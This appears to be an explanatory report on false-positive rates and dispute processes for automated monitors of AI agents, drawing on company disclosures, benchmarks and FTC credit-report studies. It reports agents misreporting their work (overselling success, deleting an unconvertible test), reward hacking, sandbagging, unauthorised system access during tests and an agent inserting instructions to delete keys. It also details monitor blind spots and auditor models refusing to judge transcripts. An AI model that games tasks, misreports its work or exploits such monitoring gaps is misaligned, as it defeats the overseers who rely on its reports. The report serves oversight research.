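# Error Rates and Dispute Processes for Automated Monitors of AI Agents

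## What does a monitor of AI agents do, and when is its flag a false positive?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages, often for hours without a person watching. Companies that build agents now run a second automated system, called a monitor, to check them. The monitor, usually another AI model, reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. When it finds any, it raises a flag, which marks a session or a single action as needing attention. A flag is a suspicion that only a further check can confirm.

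People review few flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published about its own internal agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week, or one or two in every thousand. Automated filters narrow these down, and people read about 50. Some flags are wrong, and a wrong flag can halt legitimate work or count against whoever runs the agent.

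### One session from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a small company uses an agent for overnight maintenance. The company is the agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for its work. One of its engineers has written in a maintenance ticket that all backups more than a year old should be deleted. The agent reads the ticket, finds 400 such backups and issues the command to delete them. The monitor receives the command but not the ticket, so the mass deletion appears unrequested and the task stops.

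A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent. Its full record, the transcript, contains the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and replies, each tool call (a command such as a deletion) and the tool's results. A monitor may receive only part of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and they remove tool results because these can contain hostile instructions planted in a file or web page.

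The maintenance ticket would arrive that way too, so under this design the monitor would never receive the text that clears the agent. Anthropic openly accepts a similar drawback. If the user never named a particular job, the monitor cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. Anthropic also tried withholding the user's messages, which let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had clearly asked for.

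The monitor uses the material it does receive to produce a score, which can be a yes or no or a number on a scale. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model rated the severity of the harm in already flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A second 0-to-10 scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The backup deletion might score high on both scales, but only if the grader had the ticket.

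A chosen threshold turns the score into a flag, and lowering it catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent work. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, then checks the flag. In Claude Code, a fast filter instructed to err toward blocking answers yes or no, and only what it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons before deciding. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system, which has four automated layers before the human response.

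A flag can lead to no action, an alert, a pause or a closed account, and some systems combine responses. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the classifier that the company then built for its test environments, which blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a human.

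### Review afterwards, or a block beforehand

A flag's effects depend on when the monitor runs. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers judge the suspicious ones and decide how to respond. By then the 400 backups are gone. If the flag is wrong, the harm is the reviewer's wasted time and the effects of any response.

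A monitor can instead check each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that does this, and gives mass file deletion as an example of what it looks for. The case for checking early is strongest when the damage can't be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, along with financial transactions and sent messages.

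According to Anthropic, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another route. The backup job has no other route, because its task is deletion. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the human what to do. If the agent is running without a screen where it can ask, Claude Code ends the process, so false positives can end an unattended overnight task. Wrong blocks also affect more people than they used to, because this kind of checking has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, though users can choose another setting.

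### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Monitoring a session has four possible outcomes. If the agent misbehaved, a flag is correct and the absence of one is a miss. If the agent did not misbehave, a flag is a false positive and the absence of one is correct. The same categories apply to single actions, which is how Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor. The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' work. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, though this figure is rough because there were so few cases.

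Neither test shows how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 100 of them for every 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's two rates then give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 right flags | 17 misses | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 400 false positives | 99,600 right silences | 100,000 |
| All actions | 483 | 99,617 | 100,100 |

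The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 400 out of 100,000, or 0.4%. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, here 83 out of 100. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 83 out of 483, or about 17%. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that involve real misbehaviour, here about 0.1%.

So a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 250 can still be wrong in more than four flags out of five, mainly because dangerous actions are rare. If there were 1,000 dangerous actions instead of 100, the same monitor would raise 830 right flags and the same 400 wrong ones, and its precision would be 67%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless actions that get flagged, so it is a mistake to quote it as the chance that a given flag is wrong.

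These numbers also depend on the threshold. Claude Code's fast filter, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Applied to the actions in the table, it would catch about ten more dangerous actions but also produce 8,100 more false positives.

A monitor's error rate can also look very different when counted per session, which is how operators experience errors, than when counted per action. A session may contain a hundred checked actions. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% risk of being wrongly blocked, about a third of such sessions would have at least one wrong block. Errors probably cluster, so the true share should be lower. At Gusto, which Anthropic names as a customer, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, counting both right and wrong ones.

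### What would make the backup flag false?

Using the table requires knowing which actions were dangerous. In practice, whether a flag is a false positive depends on what people claim it shows.

If the monitor flagged the deletion as harmful, whether the flag was correct depends on what data the company lost. The flag was a false positive if the 400 backups were useless. If one of them held the only copy of a customer's files, the flag was correct, even though the engineer had ordered the deletion.

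Checking a claim that nobody authorised the deletion requires different evidence, the wording of the ticket. Anthropic has its monitor interpret permission strictly. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch deletion. A ticket that specifies backups more than a year old covers all 400. If the engineer had only asked for more space on the server, the agent would have chosen those 400 itself, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the request covered them. Monitors also misjudge what a request covers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but then treated something in the session as consent when it did not cover the action.

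Claiming that an agent meant to break a rule is more serious than claiming that it broke one. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect, instructions planted by someone else have hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. If an agent deletes a shared resource because it believes the resource is its own, a flag for unauthorised deletion is correct, but a flag for deliberate sabotage is a false positive. Intent can remain unclear even after close study. A month after disclosing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic was still working out how far the models had realised that they were on the real internet.

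At the other extreme, a flag may mean only that somebody should look. To find incidents it might have overlooked, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a second scan by Claude, which again found the four incidents the company already knew about. It would be odd to call the other flags false accusations, since they only selected transcripts for a closer reading. By that standard the backup flag was right too, because a mass deletion deserves a look, but the task stopped before anybody looked. Stopping a task means acting as if the suspicion were established, and the operator will experience it as an accusation whatever the monitor's designers intended.

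In all these cases, a false positive can be defined as a flag on behaviour that did not break the rule the monitor was applying. For the backups, the rule is that an agent must not delete data in bulk without authorisation. The engineer had authorised the deletion, so the flag is a false positive, even though the monitor's conclusion was sensible given the evidence it had. Seeing the ticket would have helped the monitor much more than reasoning better about the same evidence.

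Some cases are hard to classify. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) had an AI judge record whether a session contained a given kind of misbehaviour, whether the verdict was a "tough call", and whether the behaviour was severe. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those flags concerned the tasks on which models train and not agents' sessions, but in both settings a count of false positives is only as reliable as the people or models judging the flags.

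### Who bears the cost

A false positive affects both the user, here the engineer, and the operator, though neither chose the monitor's threshold. The user loses time and perhaps a night's work. The operator has to find out what happened, restart the job and, if the flag was recorded, explain it.

False positives can indirectly cause misses by making reviewers less attentive. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators. An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides some evidence that people become less careful after many harmless alerts. Each tester had to approve or refuse a series of permission prompts, one of which contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A permission prompt is not a flag, but in both cases a person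 must pick out a rare danger from mostly harmless requests.

The developer pays for the computing used for each second review and risks frustrating its users. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. They did this because of the constant prompts, and a monitor that blocked too much good work would give them a similar reason to turn it off.

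### The comparison with credit reporting

American credit reporting has dealt with wrong entries in people's files for decades, and its accuracy and dispute procedures have a long public record. The subject is the person whose borrowing the file describes. Furnishers, which are lenders, debt collectors and other businesses, supply information about that person. A credit bureau, in law a "consumer reporting agency", compiles the information and sells it as a report. A lender then uses the report to decide whether to lend and on what terms. The subject may learn of a mistake only when a lender refuses a loan. An operator whose agent has been flagged is in much the same position, because others hold the record and act on it, and the person who decides may never look at the underlying evidence. The roles are less separate in monitoring, where a single AI company may keep the transcript, run the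 monitor, store the flag and stop the task, so an operator who complains is asking that company to judge its own work.

The comparison is weakest on who produces the evidence. The furnisher writes the entry on whether a borrower paid, but an agent under suspicion has written much of its own transcript, and its account may be wrong in its own favour. Zhang found that agents had seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions, compared with 0.1% of sessions at Transluce. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. A reviewer who took the maintenance agent's word that it had permission could clear it even if it had misread the ticket. The operator's position is closer to the borrower's. The engineer wrote the ticket before the session began, and it is good evidence as long as the agent could not edit it.

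## How often do monitors flag innocent behaviour, and why?

Suppose a company monitors a million sessions and its agents misbehave in one in 10,000, which makes 100 bad sessions and 999,900 innocent ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the bad sessions and 9,999 of the innocent ones. Its precision is 0.9%, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

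precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Before any flag, the odds that a given session is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For this monitor r/f is 90, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111. For half the flags to be right, r/f would have to be about 10,000. With 90% recall, that means a false-positive rate of 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 innocent sessions. Better recall barely helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 bad sessions but kept its 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%.

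The same monitor can therefore be fairly reliable for one kind of misbehaviour and very unreliable for another. In Transluce's study of public coding sessions, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. At that base rate, 62% of the example monitor's flags would be correct. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer than overselling, so a flag for sabotage is more likely to be wrong, even though it is the more serious accusation.

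### Adding a second stage

Large monitoring systems run their flags through further automated checks before a person reads any. Suppose a second monitor reviews the 10,089 flags from the example, keeping 90% of the right ones and passing 5% of the wrong ones. If a mistake by the first monitor doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely, precision rises to 14%. If half of the wrong flags come from a flaw the two monitors share, so that the second passes all of those and 5% of the rest, precision rises only to 1.5%.

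| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage, independent errors | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Second stage, half of the wrong flags pass both | 81 | about 5,250 | 1.5% |

Monitors make the same mistakes when they lack the same evidence. In the backup case, a second monitor that also never receives the maintenance ticket will probably agree with the first that nobody asked for the deletion, even if it is a cleverer model.

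A developer who tests the second stage on ordinary innocent sessions can easily miss this. In practice, the second stage sees only sessions that another monitor has already flagged, so its error rate on those sessions is the one that matters. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code allow a rough estimate of that rate. The fast filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and the full system blocks 0.4%, so the slower second pass upholds about one in 20 of the filter's wrong flags. It also upholds roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. These rates are close to those in the example, and they already include any mistakes the two passes share on Anthropic's own traffic.

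Adding stages can raise precision a lot, but it also makes the system miss more bad sessions. A third independent check with the same rates would leave 73 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, for a precision of 74%, and the system would miss 27 of the 100 bad sessions.

### Errors over a long session

Many monitors check actions one at a time, so small error rates add up over a session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, about 39% of innocent 500-action sessions will get at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.999^500). To keep that share down to 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000 harmless actions.

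Assuming that errors are independent gives an optimistic estimate for two stages but a pessimistic one for a long session. This monitor averages one wrong flag for every two sessions regardless of how the errors are distributed, but if they come in groups of ten, only 5% of sessions have any.

A designer can also require several suspicious actions before flagging a session. In the example, requiring three would cut the share of innocent sessions flagged from 39% to 1.4%. This helps much less if harmless actions look suspicious more often. If 1% of them do, an innocent session of 500 actions still has an 88% chance of being flagged.

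*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on recorded runs of workplace agents. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rates an action as benign, suspicious or malicious before the agent carries it out. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run. To save money, the auditor examines only the actions that simple fixed rules select. Sonnet 5.5 also tuned these rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs.

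On 149 test runs, 68 of them safe, the tuned system caught 73% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged four safe ones, or 5.9%. The three-suspicions rule accounted for eight of the catches and only one of the false positives. On a validation set of 74 runs, 33 of them safe, the system wrongly flagged eight safe runs, or 24.2%. The same rule caused five of those false positives and added only two catches. It did worse on this set because some harmless runs drew one suspicious verdict after another.

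These are small numbers, and a few unusual runs could account for much of the gap. The gap still makes it hard to quote a single error rate, because the two sets came from the same benchmark. The validation set should have been the easier one, since 32 of its 51 tasks had also appeared in the tuning data. A company whose agents take on a new kind of work could see its monitor's error rate change by as much.

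Zhang and colleagues also had the auditor examine every action. Recall on the test runs rose to 81.5%, and the false-positive rate doubled to 11.8%. The auditor made about eight judgements per run instead of two, so it had more chances to flag something, rightly or wrongly.

### Different models, different error rates

On labelled transcripts, false-positive rates run from near zero to well over half, and much of the difference comes from the choice of model. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as detectors of reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. For example, an agent told to fix a program so that it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead. The researchers gave each model the same prompt and 5,021 transcripts, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each transcript was to contain reward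 hacking.

With the threshold at 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the innocent transcripts, and Qwen 3.5 Flash flagged 3.5%. The two Llama 4 models each flagged a little over 6%. Grok 4.1 Fast, which covered only part of the collection, flagged 9.4%, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%.

GPT-5 Nano produces many false positives partly because the threshold is too low for its scores, which run high for innocent and hacked transcripts alike. Raising the threshold would remove many of the false positives but add misses. GPT-5 Nano is also worse than Qwen 3.5 Flash at telling the two kinds of transcript apart. Given a random transcript of each kind, it scores the hacked one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 96% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Because score levels differ between models, a threshold that works for one may be badly wrong for its replacement, and an operator could see more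 flags after a model change even if the agent behaves the same.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, with 22 models and 3,010 samples. Each task has a pair of responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. Some of the bad responses break safety or permission rules, some follow a misleading hint, and others exploit a loophole in how the task is scored. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. False-alarm rates varied about as much, with two Llama 3.1 models among the highest and GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast among the lowest.

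Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54), so some models can be better than others on both counts. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast had comparatively balanced results, while many models had both more misses and more false alarms than some other model. A company that defends a high false-positive rate as necessary for safety may therefore be using the wrong model.

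A monitor's instructions also affect how often it flags innocent behaviour. In one version of the test, the monitor had to quote evidence from the transcript for any misbehaviour it reported. For safety and permission violations, this requirement reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encourages over-interpretation when a transcript contains easily quoted text about misbehaviour. A quotation attached to a flag is therefore weaker evidence of misbehaviour than it seems.

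The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. After training on permission violations in code, it missed none of them, down from 59%, and wrongly flagged only 3% of innocent code. However, this version missed 86% of cases where code exploited a scoring loophole. Training on examples of giving in to hints produced a model that missed few violations in any category but flagged between 64% and 93% of innocent responses, depending on the category. Reporting only this model's recall would hide those false alarms.

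### Can monitors tell failure from cheating?

An agent that tries honestly and fails can leave much the same record as one that cheats, because both may report that they finished a job when they didn't. Honest failure is also far more common than cheating, so a monitor that confuses the two will mostly flag honest agents.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a test built around this problem. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The tools let it cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without supporting evidence. A program replayed each run to check whether the agent had done either, then recalculated the score with the manipulation undone. If the score did not change, the manipulation had not inflated it.

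An agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced 60 runs. It attempted one of the two known exploits in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the remaining two runs. Several monitors judged the same runs under two sets of instructions. One set defined manipulation as exactly the two known exploits, and the other as anything that raises the score without real progress.

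| Monitor | Definition of manipulation | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two listed actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two listed actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Simple program with two fixed rules | Two listed actions | 14 | 1 |

Under the changed instructions, the Llama monitor flagged none of the honest failures, down from more than half, but it missed ten of the 14 exploits. Gemini did better on the same input and was also much better at the task itself, completing nine of ten clean runs to Llama's two. Kezendirane points out that the models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that Gemini monitored better because it was more skilled at the task. The sample is also small, so one false positive in 35 is compatible with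 a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

Even a false-positive rate near 3% would be a burden where cheating is rare. Among 1,000 honest failures and ten exploits, a monitor with Gemini's better results in the table would catch about six exploits and wrongly flag about 29 honest failures.

The program with two fixed rules beat every model on the exploits it was written for, and a disputed flag from it would be easy to check, but it misses exploits its rules don't cover. Kezendirane tried a third trick, in which the agent added extra orders to its list and completed those to raise the percentage. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, though it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The Llama monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing orders that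 were still on the list. Someone disputing one of those flags could correctly refute the explanation even though the flag was right.

### Realistic transcripts and realistic volumes

Much of the evidence comes from short exchanges, while deployed agents work through long chains of tool calls. For the four strongest models that covered every source in the RH-Detect collection, Quan and colleagues found accuracy 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on two sets of multi-turn, tool-using transcripts than on the rest. Recall fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, and balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent transcripts correctly cleared, fell by 11.0 to 16.1. These ranges imply that at least three quarters of the fall in balanced accuracy came from misses rather than false positives.

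The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool use, because the transcripts also differ in length, subject and how people labelled them. It also excludes transcripts over 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a night's work by an agent can be much longer. Misses again seem to be a serious problem at greater lengths. Martin and Roger, cited by Kezendirane, found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions two to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

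In November 2026, OpenTools published a much-simplified account of the false-alarm problem, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which carries the heading "3,000 False Alarms for Every 2,000 Real Catches". The article is almost certainly based on *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by Hall and Thompson (2026), which covers the same kinds of misbehaviour, reports similar catch rates and discusses the same $400,000 investigation.

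Hall and Thompson tested five models as monitors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitors were much stronger than those in most tests. They used existing agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in these transcripts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitor caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because researchers had typically instructed the agents to do it and then edited the instruction out of the agents' reasoning.

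Hall and Thompson compared the models' recall with the false-positive rate set at 5%, meaning that each model wrongly flags one innocent transcript in 20. The 5% therefore doesn't measure how often a deployed monitor would be wrong. The headline ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches, a precision of 40%, depends just as much on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of sessions contained misbehaviour. If only one session in 10,000 did, the same monitor would raise about 510 false alarms for each catch.

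Hall and Thompson think current auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average, but not feasible where it is vital to catch almost every case. An average can still be accurate if someone can estimate the errors and subtract them, but that doesn't help an operator whose job has stopped because of one of those errors.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the hardest innocent cases. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and an AI judge agreed, which made the labels cleaner but removed the doubtful cases that people would be most likely to dispute. In two further simulations of several agents working together, their system caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. Zero errors in 20 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The researchers say future harmless runs should include, among other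 things, legitimate sensitive operations, a category that would cover deleting 400 old backups on instruction.

### What AI companies report about their own monitors

Even if a company publishes only how many records its monitors flag, readers can work out a ceiling on the false-positive rate, because wrong flags cannot outnumber flags. Anthropic's internal monitors flag one or two of every thousand session records. If almost all the records are innocent, at most about 0.2% of innocent ones are flagged. That is less than a tenth of the best rate in RH-Detect, perhaps because most ordinary work looks nothing like reward hacking. The ceiling does not determine precision, the share of flags that are correct. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records in a week, and those flags could be mostly right or nearly all wrong.

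The 0.4% rate for Claude Code is more informative, because Anthropic measured it directly on its employees' work. It is based on about 40 wrong blocks, so the true rate for that work could be between roughly 0.3% and 0.5% through chance alone. The rate for customers may fall well outside that range, because their work may differ from that of Anthropic's staff.

Some of Anthropic's other tests concern misses. In an alignment audit before deployment, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, working alone, found only one of three saboteur models. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. The result is a good argument for human review, but it doesn't measure how many innocent models the auditor would have flagged.

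OpenAI described its internal monitoring in March 2026 and again in October. Ellis's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that the monitor in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its maximum reasoning effort. It covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and was given everything the agent had received and done, including its reasoning. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. A monitor like that would have had access to the maintenance ticket, which a monitor in Claude Code would not. OpenAI was also running several monitors over each session, some of them older models. Using a mix of models is a reasonable way to make their errors less alike, though models given the same incomplete record can still make the same mistake.

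The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, as well as some they had not. This is evidence of good recall on the kind of behaviour people notice. It doesn't show how often the monitor raises false positives, because a monitor that flagged every session would pass the same test.

By 29 October OpenAI had moved to a layered system. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 an investigative agent and layer 3 an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Based on the earlier arithmetic, the probes are the most promising part of the design, because they use different evidence from a reviewer that reads text and so may make different mistakes. The later layers could also correct errors if they bring in facts from outside the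 transcript, such as the ticket.

OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. These tests all start from behaviour that the monitors ought to catch, so they mainly measure recall. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic. These audits are the best suited of its tests to measuring false positives, because the traffic is largely ordinary work. To be useful to operators, they would need to count false positives at each layer, since a flag that layer 2 dismisses does far less harm than one that reaches a person.

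OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can create friction for harmless users and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Because "potentially harmful" activity can include harmless requests, the increase could reflect much better detection, many more mistakes or some of each. OpenAI's customers therefore have their own reason to want a count of mistaken blocks.

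### Where the wrong flags come from

The simplest cause is missing context, as in the backup case. The recordings that Zhang and colleagues used identified browser clicks only by the number of the page element, without the text of the button or link. Their system missed some unsafe clicks for that reason, and it would be just as unable to recognise that a harmless click was harmless.

Supplying more context can make a weak monitor flag more innocent behaviour. When Kezendirane added a structured summary of what had changed after each action, the Llama monitor, under the instructions that listed two forbidden actions, flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures, up from ten. It also flagged seven of ten scripted runs in which the agent had done everything properly, up from none. The summary did not raise Gemini's false-positive count. So the ticket would help only a monitor that can read it correctly.

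Monitors wrongly flag some honest failures because the end result can look the same as cheating. But some flags that seem to have this cause are closer to random. In a larger experiment, with 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, Kezendirane found that the Llama monitor flagged failures only modestly more often than successes. In nearly all of those failures, the agent's visible score was lower than its real progress, so there was no inflated score to raise suspicion. The monitor was mostly unreliable, and teaching it to tell failure from cheating would have fixed only part of the problem.

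A monitor can also correctly flag a harmful action but misidentify who is responsible. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated security team of several agents. A phishing email persuades the first agent to pass on false instructions, and a later agent acts on them and tries to add the attacker to a list of trusted senders. Blocking that change is correct, but a record that called the later agent malicious would be false, because it had trusted another agent's output. The mistake would matter more if the agents belonged to different operators.

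An agent's motives are even harder to judge. In one example from OpenAI's internal monitoring, an automated process kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of these requests, the agent began to answer with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some people who read the same words disagreed and took them as a real effort to make the requests stop.

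Other wrong flags come from refusals. An AI model that audits transcripts has its own safety training and may refuse to read one that contains harmful material. Hall and Thompson had to leave out Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 because both refused to classify the logs. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, reasoning that it is safer to stop an agent that nobody can check. The provider's safeguards rejected 15 of the tuned system's 347 requests. Fourteen of the rejections were in unsafe runs. The other was in a safe run and accounts for one of the four false positives on the test set. One refusal occurred because a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds. When the researchers removed that word, the request was no longer refused.

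An operator in that position would have to contest a flag indicating that the agent had behaved badly enough to stop, even though the auditor had never reached a verdict. Recording faults could also make innocent behaviour look like misconduct. If the logging software saved an empty file in place of the maintenance ticket, even a monitor with full access would flag the agent for inventing its orders. Reviewers can catch these errors only if the record distinguishes a missing document from one that never existed, and an auditor's refusal to judge from a finding of misconduct.

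Finally, the rule may be unclear. Research projects, for example, define reward hacking differently. SpecBench, a benchmark that Kezendirane discusses, counts the whole gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, even though its creators report that deliberate exploits are rare and that most of the gap comes from ordinary failures. An agent whose program works on the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has broken the rule under that definition, but has only written a bad program under Kezendirane's. Quan and colleagues kept the original labels when they combined eleven datasets, so some of the errors they counted may be disagreements about what reward hacking is.

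A precise rule does not prevent false flags on its own. The Llama monitor flagged 20 of 35 honest failures when its instructions defined manipulation as exactly two actions and listed honest mistakes that did not count. With the broader definition it flagged none. The broader version also had the monitor judge separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated the score, which may have let it record a failure without calling it cheating. The experiment changed both the definition and the questions, so the results don't show which change helped. Separate questions would benefit operators in any case, because a flag labelled only "misbehaviour" doesn't tell them which accusation they have to answer.

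## How can the error rate be measured, and what do credit report studies teach?

A working monitor reads sessions that nobody has labelled, so somebody has to decide afterwards which of its flags were wrong. Credit reporting has faced the same problem for decades. By 2004, published estimates of how often errors affected Americans' credit reports ranged from less than 1%, in an industry study of people whom lenders had turned down, to 79%, in a study by a consumer group that asked people to check their own reports.

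Congress had by then ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the question properly. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) gives the study's main results.

### How the FTC checked 2,968 credit reports

The FTC started with a random sample of 200,100 people from the files of the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. It trimmed the sample to 174,680 so that each bureau's share matched the size of its database. Two pilot studies had attracted too many people with good credit scores, which summarise how risky it is to lend to someone. The same imbalance would have biased the main study, because reports with low scores tend to have more errors, so the FTC divided the sample into 25 score bands and set a target for each. It sent invitations in ten waves, sending more to people with below-average scores and offering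 them $75 instead of $25. It invited about 28,500 people, but about 3,000 invitations were undeliverable. Of the remaining 25,500 or so people, 1,001 gave usable interviews, a response rate of 3.9%.

Participants received copies of their reports, usually one from each bureau, and went through them by phone with a trained study associate. The associate cleared up misunderstandings, such as an unfamiliar company name that another part of the report explained. If the participant still suspected an error, the associate asked what was wrong and what the entry should say. The main counts cover only "potentially material" errors, meaning those that could affect a credit score, so they exclude mistakes such as a misspelt street name. Examples of potentially material errors are a wrongly recorded late payment, an account belonging to someone else, or the same debt listed twice.

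The associate then wrote dispute letters, which participants signed and mailed to the bureaus under the ordinary legal procedure. The law generally gives a bureau 30 to 45 days to investigate. The team waited at least eight weeks, then pulled new reports and checked them for changes.

A score can also change over eight weeks for unrelated reasons, such as a changed balance or an old entry dropping off. To exclude these, analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used score, worked from a "frozen file", a copy of the report as it stood when the participant reviewed it. They first recalculated the score as if the participant were right about everything. If the bureau had made only some of the changes, they recalculated it with just those.

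| Result | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed the report in response | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose into a better risk tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

The risk tiers here are bands of credit scores that car lenders treat alike, so the 52 people in the last row might have been offered a lower interest rate. Most score changes were small, but 27 people gained more than 50 points on at least one report.

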